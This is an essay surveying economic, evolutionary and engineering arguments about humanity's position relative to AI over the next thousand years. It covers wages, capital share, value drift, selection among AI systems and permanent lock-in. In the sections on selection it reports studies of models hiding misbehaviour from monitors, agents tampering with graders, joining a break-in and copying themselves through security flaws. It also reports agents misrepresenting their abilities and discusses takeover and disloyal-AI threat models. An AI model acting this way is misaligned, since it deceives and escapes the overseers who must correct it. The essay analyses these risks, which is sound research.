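Output $Y$ is technology $A$ multiplied by powers of labor $L$, capital $K$ and land. The wage is the output one more worker adds, $aY/L$, where $a$ is the exponent on labor. Every AGI counts as an extra worker. With exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by 60% if AGI multiplies the workforce by ten and nothing else changes. If factories, roads and other capital also grow tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would make up the loss.

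So innovation could keep wages up for a long time, and Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years after AGI arrives. But productivity can't keep growing forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by more than $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows and the number of AGIs keeps rising, scarce land and energy push wages down.

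The model has a harsher implication for anyone who needs land to eat. The rent on a unit of land is $cY/N$, so the amount of land that a wage can rent is

$$\frac{aY/L}{cY/N} = \frac{aN}{cL}.$$

Technology drops out of the formula because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. If the workforce grows a thousandfold, a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land. People can then feed themselves from wages only if growing food takes far less land than before. In a purely human economy, wages that fall below subsistence recover to that level because workers starve and labor becomes scarce. With AGIs that need less energy than a human body, wages could stay below human subsistence.

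Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The longer-run estimate is better argued than the 20-year one, which depends on AGI arriving soon and multiplying faster than the equipment it works with. In Restrepo's model, average wages stay above their pre-AGI level, although labor's share of total income shrinks towards zero. The results differ mainly because computing power in Restrepo's model can keep expanding without being limited by a fixed stock of land. That may be a fair simplification over a few decades, but it is a large assumption over a thousand years.

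### Living on capital

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Pensioners already live on such income. But someone with no wage, no property and no government benefits would have nothing to live on, however large the economy was.

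Many people are close to that position now. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. People in that half hold their wealth mostly in their homes, which would contribute little to an economy of robots and data centers.

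Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, think the past does not fit Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. When workers are scarce relative to tools, another tool adds little and another worker adds a lot. As the rich accumulated capital, they therefore lowered the return on it and raised wages, which limited inequality. If robots can do the workers' jobs, this no longer happens. Capital stays productive however much of it there is, and nearly all income goes to its owners.

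Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 1 means one person receives everything. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, some people would save more than others and pull further ahead. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries could no longer catch up in the usual way, by bringing in machines and know-how for underused workers.

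Very little redistribution would be enough to keep everyone alive. If world output grew a thousandfold and the population stayed the same, 1% of it, shared equally, would give each person ten times today's average income. Trammell and Patel point out that governments could tax more heavily than they do now, since nobody would need an incentive to work. But capital can leave a country that taxes it. A factory that needs no workers can move anywhere, so the country may soon have nothing left to tax unless other countries tax capital too.

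### What one percent a year does

Trammell and Patel are mostly concerned with which humans would own the capital. It is also possible that humans as a group would end up with very little of it. Suppose that human-owned wealth grows 1% a year slower than the whole economy. After ten years the human share is down by about 10%, which people might not notice. After a thousand years it is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

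or about 0.004% of its starting level.

If the economy grows by 2% a year, it will be some 400 million times larger by then. Although the human owners would have lost almost all of their share of it, they would be about 17,000 times richer than they are today, provided that others still respect their property.

A gap like this can open in several ways. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that investors never capture all the value a new industry creates. If 1% goes to independent AIs in each round of investment and they reinvest it, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. Millidge compares humans to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power but lost its dominance because growth came from factories and railways rather than farmland. Humans also have to spend some of their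 income on living, while an AI could reinvest nearly all of its income.

But the gap might be zero. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that, if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone will earn the same return and shares of wealth will stay as they are today. A reader of Millidge's essay objected that no wealth would leak to AIs that faithfully served their owners, because those AIs would have no interests of their own to save for. The size of the gap matters a great deal. If it were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, humans would keep 37% of their share after a thousand years.

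The figure of 17,000 also doesn't account for the fixed supply of land on Earth, which can't grow 400 million times along with the output of goods. Suppose that humans start out owning everything, that their share falls to 0.004%, and that they can afford the same share of the planet's land as of everything else. All of humanity would have an area about the size of Delaware, or less than a square meter for each person now alive. People who never sold their land would avoid this, and so might people who moved into space. But those who kept their land would have to hold on to something extremely valuable to others for a very long time.

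Human owners would stay very rich and safe only as long as nobody took their property. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that they lose it for good, the chance of keeping it for a thousand years is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. If they lost it, humans would depend on someone's charity or be gone. For at least an even chance of keeping it that long, the risk would have to be no more than about 0.07% a year.

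### Would anyone take it?

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubted that AIs would have much reason to seize humans' wealth by force. They expect AIs to enter the economy gradually, under laws and norms that help everyone, including AIs, to cooperate. By the time AIs could overpower humans, they'd already be receiving almost all the income, so seizing the rest would gain them little and would damage rules they rely on themselves. Erdil pointed out that the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't, because it isn't worth it. He also doubted that AIs would act together as a class, any more than young people unite to rob the old. Besiroglu added that different goals don't by themselves cause wars. Since fighting is wasteful, both sides usually do better with a settlement, unless they misjudge each other's strength or refuse to bargain over something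 they hold sacred.

Patel replied that the East India Company and Cortés had not been content to trade, and that AIs, many of them copies of one another, might find it easier to cooperate among themselves than with humans. Patel also objected that a peaceful settlement can itself be a takeover. People who know they would lose a war may accept whatever small concessions they can get. Besiroglu thought a peaceful outcome much less worrying, and perhaps good for humans. Erdil, following the economist Robin Hanson, said that much of what people fear about AI is really fast change. (Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel has invested in it.)

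Erdil's argument is strongest when the human share is already tiny. In the example above, if humans begin by owning everything, they still own half after 69 years. An AI coalition that could seize that half would double its wealth, a much bigger temptation than an extra 0.004%. The most dangerous time may therefore be the middle of the transition, when AIs are already strong and humans still own a lot. Once the human share is tiny, AIs gain little by taking it, but doing so may also do them little harm if they can strip humans of their rights without weakening their own. The restraint also has to hold every year, and an arrangement that suits AIs for a century could stop suiting them in the next, when they need the land.

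Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose out without AIs seizing power or planning anything. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, rebel or refuse orders. A company needs workers and customers. It may be sensible for a state or company to replace any of them with AI, and those that hold back will lose ground to competitors. Once the replacement is complete, the votes and laws may remain, but governments will have much less reason to pay attention to them.

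Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenues and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. An AI-funded state could go further, because it could also automate the police and the army. They think that relying on redistribution to replace wages would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes or their work.

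They distinguish two levels of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be healthy and rich but no longer direct the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that sequence, by ensuring that people's needs are met.

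This is a better account of how property rights could erode than a sudden robbery by AIs. Erdil's reasons for AIs to respect the rules don't answer it, because the rules themselves could change through taxes, zoning or new laws that AIs help to write. Humans might approve many of the changes. But governments also serve people for reasons other than depending on them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, though pensioners do vote and have children who pay taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are sound when the money arrives may last for generations. That is encouraging for the next century, but it is weak evidence about the next thousand years.

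*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead to revolts or bans that stop the process partway. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, so resistance would become harder as the need for it became clearer.

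Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power after losing their economic role, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. They have in mind technologies such as engineered viruses, preferably in a form that couldn't devastate the whole world. A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team commented under their essay that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep the human population small and closely watched. That seems right, and it makes the ability to destroy a poor basis for a democracy meant to last a thousand years.

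For now, humans have better leverage, because AI can't survive without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could mine, build, repair and power everything they need if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens, because robots break down and much industrial skill exists only in workers' heads. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. But Lee thinks AI could direct a society of human laborers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it could survive without them. The difference between 10 and 50 years is minor over a thousand years. Unless AI never becomes self-sufficient, humans would spend most of that time without this protection.

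### How long is a thousand years?

The compounding example assumed growth of 2% a year throughout. At the 20% to 30% a year that Growiec and Prettner think possible after full automation, the same 400-million-fold growth would take roughly 75 to 110 years. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labor.

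The table shows how long the economy takes to grow 400 million times larger. The last two columns cover the same period and apply the earlier assumptions of a 1% yearly loss of share and a 0.5% yearly risk of losing everything.

| Growth per year | Years needed | Human share left, compared with the start | Chance of still having the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid scenario) | 576 | 0.3% | 6% |
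| 5.3% (AI experts, rapid scenario) | 383 | 2% | 15% |
| 30% | 75 | 47% | 69% |
| 100% (output doubles yearly) | 29 | 75% | 87% |

Faster growth looks much safer in this table only because the losses are set at a fixed rate per year. They might instead depend on growth. Millidge expects new owners to replace old ones faster when the economy grows faster, and each new kind of technology or business is another chance for laws and alliances to change. In that case, all the losses in the first row could happen within 29 years. This is the distinction between state risks, which build up with time, and step risks, which come with change. A person who worries mainly about step risks should count doublings of the economy rather than years, and every row has about 29 doublings.

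Growth can't continue at any of these rates for very long. In *This Can't Go On*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even today's growth is too fast to last another 10,000 years. After about 8,200 years at 2%, the economy would be $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. People could in principle value new experiences ever more highly without using more matter, but Karnofsky argues that every atom would eventually need to support someone whose year was about 20 billion times better than a perfect one. He concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, collapse, or explode and then hit its limits.

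Some readers answered that this was a problem for people a few thousand years from now. Karnofsky replied by imagining an observer billions of years old, to whom the current rate of growth would seem to have only just started. The limits may also be much less than 10,000 years away. If energy use grew in step with output at 2% a year, humanity would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 460 years. At 30% growth, it would take about 35 years. Efficiency and space travel could delay this, but at 30% a year the economy would still reach the limit set by the galaxy's atoms in about 620 years. If AI causes explosive growth, that growth must end well before 3026, and the economy would barely grow for most of the millennium.

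Owners with a shrinking share do much worse in an economy like that. Suppose the human share shrinks by 1% a year while output grows at 2% a year until it is a thousand times larger, which takes about 350 years, and then stops growing. People end the millennium about 30 times richer than they are today if their share stops shrinking when growth stops, but about 23 times poorer if it keeps shrinking at the same rate.

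## Evolutionary arguments: changing values and replacement

The economic models treat humans as a fixed group that either keeps its share of the world or loses it. Over a thousand years the group itself will change, and people in 3026 may care about very different things from people today. Writers on the long-term future call this value drift when it happens gradually. Robin Hanson argues that human values would change beyond recognition even if nobody built advanced AI. His argument has three premises:

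1. Human cultures are very plastic, so people can grow up to hold a very wide range of values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will probably soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours. At fifty times today's pace, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty years. At a hundred times, it would take ten, and people would share the world with younger generations who were foreign to them and more powerful.

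Ege Erdil made a similar point about control in the 2025 interview with Patel. He said that even without AI, he would be surprised if biological humans as we know them were still making all the important decisions in a million years, with a culture we would recognize. That is hard to dispute over a million years, but a thousand years is only about forty human generations, too few for natural evolution to change people much. Any large biological change by 3026 would have to come from people altering their own genes or brains.

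A lot of anthropological research supports the first premise. The second is more approximate, since nobody has a good measure of how fast values change. Patel mentioned that English has changed more slowly since literacy became common, although economic growth has been much faster since then. Erdil replied that writing may have preserved the language better than it preserved other customs.

The third premise is a bigger problem for the claim that AI makes little difference. Hanson bases it on past trends and theories of growth, but the explosive growth that economists discuss depends on AI doing nearly all the work. Without AI, the pace might stay near today's. The people of 3026 would still differ from us at least as much as we differ from the people of 1026.

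Hanson also thinks the present civilization could lose out to an entirely human one. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that cultures stay adaptive only with enough variety and selection among them. Otherwise they drift into habits that don't help them last. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella reports Hanson's warning that today's world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

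### What to compare AI with

If Hanson is even partly right, a future run by AI should be compared with a future run by altered humans, because the present cannot be preserved for a thousand years. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will have replaced people like us as the main force in the world by 3026, and that without AI there would be a 50% chance that humans with unrecognizable values would have replaced us instead. AI then adds 30 percentage points to the chance of displacement, rather than 80.

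If AI brings a 10% chance of extinction, Hanson's argument about value drift gives no comparable reason to discount that risk. Ord estimates that natural disasters have only about a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in the next thousand years. Value drift by itself would not kill everyone, though other technologies might.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, interprets Hanson's argument as an accusation of prejudice. On this reading, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, rob and overthrow governments, and more likely to want things that would leave the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong, which leaves only bias towards one's own kind to explain the fear. He expects AIs to be fairly like us because people will design them for social roles made for humans,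 and because laws and norms will restrain them as they restrain us.

Carlsmith finds this part under-argued, because an AI trained to work in a human economy need not share human values, and laws may stop restraining AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes more seriously the claim that future humans will be stranger than we expect, but he doesn't see it as a reason to relax about AI. If drift would make the future worthless by our standards, people who care about the future have a reason to influence what their human descendants value too.

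Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, even beings who want to maximize suffering. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after full reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then abolition was progress by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed, and if he is right, we can't assume that the Greeks would have endorsed the changes.

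Carlsmith has the stronger argument here, since a loss that would have happened anyway is still a loss. The comparison matters more for deciding what to do. In the example above, a permanent ban on AI would prevent only 30 points of displacement, and preventing the other 50 would require people to control their own descendants. Hanson points out in *AI is Acceleration* that this would take unprecedented powers over them. Carlsmith is also uneasy about such control.

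### Strange descendants, or none

In the interview, Patel objected that AI would bring a different kind of change, not just the same change sooner. Erdil said he had never seen a good argument for that. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases one from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. This applies less clearly to human descendants, though it might seem to condemn them too, as Hanson's title suggests. They will live in circumstances no human has known, but unless people redesign them, they will start life with brains much like ours and the same capacity for love, boredom and pain. The makers of an AI have to train anything similar into it.

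Patel suggested that speed also matters, because slower change gives more of the people alive some influence over it. Parents teach their children, voters repeal laws, and each generation rejects part of what the last one wanted. If one person with a very powerful AI determines the outcome in a year, almost nobody else has a say. Erdil agreed that this case would be different, but he expects a broad process of automation instead.

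Erdil also doubts that choices made now can do much to shape values in a thousand years. He thinks the technology and economy of the time determine which values work. He argues that slavery ended mainly because industrial societies had less use for it, and cites Russia, which freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel replied with the example of ancient Rome, where perhaps 20% of people were slaves. A historian had told him that slavery reached that level because the Roman economy was so mature. If Erdil is right, the values people give today's AIs may have little effect on 3026. But his view is also a reason for worry, because values that protect people might not last in an economy that no longer needs people.

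Hanson goes furthest, arguing in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that AIs are literally our descendants. He says that most of what shapes human behavior now passes through culture rather than DNA, and that people are giving AIs human traits such as friendship, laughter, law and democracy, which AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. He concludes that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. But nobody is obliged to want what natural selection rewards, and people who use contraception already choose otherwise. Someone could also accept descendants with odd opinions but not descendants who killed the rest of the family.

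Hanson hopes that outdated minds could retire peacefully and live off their investments, though he admits that this is far from assured in a world that changes so fast. He also points out that people who think AIs are far more dangerous than human descendants must think those descendants very unlikely to kill their elders, and he asks how sure they are. They can be fairly sure, because grown children have always been stronger than their aged parents and have very rarely killed them. Love, law and the expectation of growing old themselves restrain them, and AIs would not share that expectation.

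Nearly everyone alive today will be dead by 3026 even without an AI takeover, unless medicine changes that. Their human descendants, however strange, could enjoy their lives and change their values again, but there will be no descendants if AI kills everyone.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a speculative proposal by the biologists Rainey and Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Their precedent is the fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells. The smaller microbe's descendants still supply energy inside our cells, but they can no longer live on their own. People could likewise survive a merger with AI but have very little control.

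### Natural selection among AI systems

Hanson's argument leaves open which way values will drift. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts that AIs will become more selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others. AIs can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, and the behavior persists because the killers have more offspring. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths.

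Natural selection needs only three conditions, which non-living things can also meet. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. Companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, or reuse the same data and designs. Customers and rival developers copy the successful systems and drop the rest.

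Competition could reward bad behavior even if no one wants it to. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and others will copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less scrupulous AIs may outcompete them.

A small advantage is enough if there are many generations. If systems with some trait leave $1+s$ copies for every copy left by the others, the ratio of the two kinds after $n$ generations is

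$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^n,$$

where $p_0$ is the share that had the trait at the start. The table shows how long a trait takes to spread from one system in a million to half of them.

| Length of a generation | 0.1% advantage | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years (humans) | 346,000 years | 34,700 years | 3,620 years |
| 1 year | 13,800 years | 1,390 years | 145 years |
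| 1 month | 1,150 years | 116 years | 12 years |
| 1 day | 38 years | 3.8 years | 5 months |

A thousand years is therefore short for selection among humans but could be extremely long for selection among AIs. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. But the table's figures apply only if the advantage never changes direction and nobody interferes.

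### Who controls the breeding

The Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, shows where people could interfere. It splits the change in the average of any trait $z$ over one generation into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right) + \mathrm{E}_{\text{sel}}\left[z' - z\right].$$

Here $f$ is an individual's reproductive success, $\bar f$ is the average success, and $z'$ is the expected trait of its offspring. The first part is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' success. That difference comes mostly from small random mutations in nature and from design in AI.

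Design can easily outweigh a small selective advantage. If a rare trait has a 1% advantage but developers remove it from 2% of the systems that would have inherited it, its odds are multiplied by about 0.99 (1.01 × 0.98) each generation, and it dies out. If they remove it from only 0.5%, it spreads. The outcome therefore depends on whether developers can recognize the trait and want to remove it.

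Boudry and Friederich make this objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI meets the three conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They consider AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that people select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering.

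Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AIs for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money.

In a 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they have lost it. But they think the first can turn into the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers never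 bred cattle for intelligence, whereas AI developers compete to make their systems smarter, and smarter systems are better at deceiving people. AI and humans also share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take some that people need to live.

Having AIs design their successors doesn't remove the problem. In Harris's model, AIs design the next generation and humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. The systems don't necessarily get better at winning computing power, since a capable AI may design poor successors. But if reproductive success has a limit, and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, the population converges on the most successful kind of system it can reach. If deceiving human evaluators increases success beyond what real ability achieves, evolution selects for both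 ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. That could work for mathematics, but nobody has an objective test of whether an AI would stay loyal after gaining power.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a way for selection to favor AIs that help people. Copies of one AI share software and hardware, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. Helping people slows an AI line's growth somewhat in normal times, but it can save the line after a disaster if people restore helpful AIs first.

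This works only if people can tell helpful AIs from selfish ones, and only while AIs need people to restore them. Checking how AIs behave takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave it to others. AIs may also learn to repair themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help to matter. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favor some helpfulness but not enough for humans to survive. In their model, an AI population that can't restore itself never drives human numbers to zero, because it weakens as people decline.

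### Whether people already select for these traits

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a small scale. Each run had 20 AI agents doing arithmetic for 25 rounds. All used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and their instructions were reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. The agents had no information about the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

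In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, they paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote, with no fine for mistakes. Their answers became about half as long, and accuracy fell to 10%. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, though the market did not penalize correct answers. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though the increase was not statistically significant. Rewording the instructions therefore doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

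This is good evidence that a market can change a trait it doesn't directly reward within 25 rounds, but not that markets breed a desire for power. The first market made the agents better at their job, which fits Boudry and Friederich's view that the result depends on what the breeders reward. An earlier study by Ying and others, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite, is closer to what Hendrycks fears. Agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so.

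Training can also reward deception directly. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which researchers penalized a model when its reasoning showed misbehavior, and the model learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping. They also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

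Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They say that evolution did not cause this copying, but that the copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argue that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behavior, and so may miss a rare catastrophic failure.

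Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years by looking only at their behavior and appearance. He considers AI deception only apparent, since deceiving someone has no effect on a deployed model's future copies. This overlooks that if a developer trains the next version on behavior that fooled the grader, the behavior spreads whether or not the model has any interests. But Boudry is right that this is far from AI lines competing for their own survival over many generations, which nobody has yet observed outside experiments.

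### Holding competition back

Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented worldwide coordination could stop the competition, and therefore the selection. That coordination would have to last as long as selfish systems had an advantage. Lo and Zhao find that when human control makes AIs helpful, their helpfulness fades after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

The same pressure would act on AIs that faithfully carry out human wishes. In a later talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones that aim only at growth and power. Owners who spend part of their wealth on beauty or on relieving suffering would steadily fall behind owners who reinvest everything. Patient owners could copy the locusts' methods and put off spending until the competition was over, but they might have to wait a very long time. One reader of the talk thought defenders would probably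 have the advantage in space, so leaving the locusts unchecked might reduce the future's value by only about 20%.

Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete central control over AI reproduction. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of self-copying AIs escaping permanently would make such an escape likely within a thousand years. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing such AIs, but he thinks an escape might not be permanent, because tame AIs could hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. However, a self-sufficient AI would not need humans the way parasites need their hosts.

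## Engineering arguments: whether AI could make an order permanent

Restraints on competition among AIs last only as long as someone enforces them, and governments fall or change policy. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could change this by letting people build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal could be democracy, reverence for one religion or a ban on certain weapons.

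Lasting a thousand years is much easier than lasting a million. An institution with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but practically no chance of lasting a million. Some objections therefore refute the claim that an order could last a million years but not the claim that it could last a thousand.

### Why regimes end

Finnveden and colleagues begin with what has ended or transformed past regimes: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technology, and revolt. They then ask whether each cause would still operate in a world with AGI.

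Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders. There has never been one, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that the technology to run one is recent, so the lack of a world government so far is weak evidence about the future.

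Death forces every regime to find successors, who may want something different. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AIs don't age, and backup copies would protect them from assassins. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging, evidently because most lose power for some other reason first.

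New technology can favor new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people or AIs have invented everything important. It could also stop mattering earlier, if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a rival catch up.

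Revolts usually succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. A regime whose soldiers, police and engineers were all loyal AIs would not have this weakness, and it could also use AIs to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, assigning an AI to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, some six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to about 1% of today's world output in roughly 11 to 36 years.

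### Storing a goal for a thousand years

Judges applying a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about things they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead, either an AI that has learned in detail what the founders wanted or a digital copy of a founder's brain. Whenever a hard question arose, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

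A digital mind would be a very long string of zeros and ones. If a stray particle flips one of them, a computer can compare several copies and restore the version that most of them share. A copy that is destroyed can likewise be replaced from the others. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, for example by fire or carelessness. A single copy then has a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. With five copies that are never replaced, the chance that at least one survives is still only about 0.02%.

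Now suppose that the owners check every copy once a year and replace any that are missing. They lose the information only if all $n$ copies fail in the same year, so the chance of losing it within a thousand years is

$$1-(1-0.01^n)^{1000} \approx 1000 \times 0.01^n.$$

That is about 10% with two copies, 0.1% with three and one in ten million with five. Nearly all the safety comes from the repairs, and the copies can be quite fragile.

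Extra copies do not guard against a single cause that destroys them all. Library Innovation Lab's *will we ever solve the problem of losing data* (2026) lists several risks that copies can share. They might all be in one place, under one administrator or one government, come from one faulty batch, or depend on one source of money. If an event that destroys all five copies has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of loss over a thousand years is back to about 10%, almost a million times higher than from independent accidents alone, and a sixth copy under the same control would not help. Copies of an AI are especially exposed to this because they share every flaw in its design, and error correction would preserve those flaws.

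Errors can also occur while an AI is running. Finnveden and colleagues propose doing each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only doubles the extra hardware.

### Keeping the AIs loyal

Perfect storage preserves the original goal, but the AIs that run a society also have to learn, which might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously because human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, and the same may be true of AI.

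They therefore look for ways to keep an institution on course even if individual AIs drift. The institution could often reset its AIs to a state it had already tested. Copies that had learned less, and so had less opportunity to drift, could supervise AIs that had learned a lot. For important decisions, the institution could brief several fresh copies in different ways and see whether they agreed.

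Voting among copies of an AI, like storing several copies of a file, does not protect against errors that all the copies share. If nine AIs each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A clever but wrong argument could mislead all nine.

Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets such an input and using tools that read its internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit enough resources could eventually build AIs transparent enough for this.

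As a last resort, the institution could forbid its AIs to think about anything that might change their values, even if this stopped progress in philosophy, or even in technology. That would probably work for a while, but a society that had stopped learning would be badly prepared for dangers its founders hadn't foreseen.

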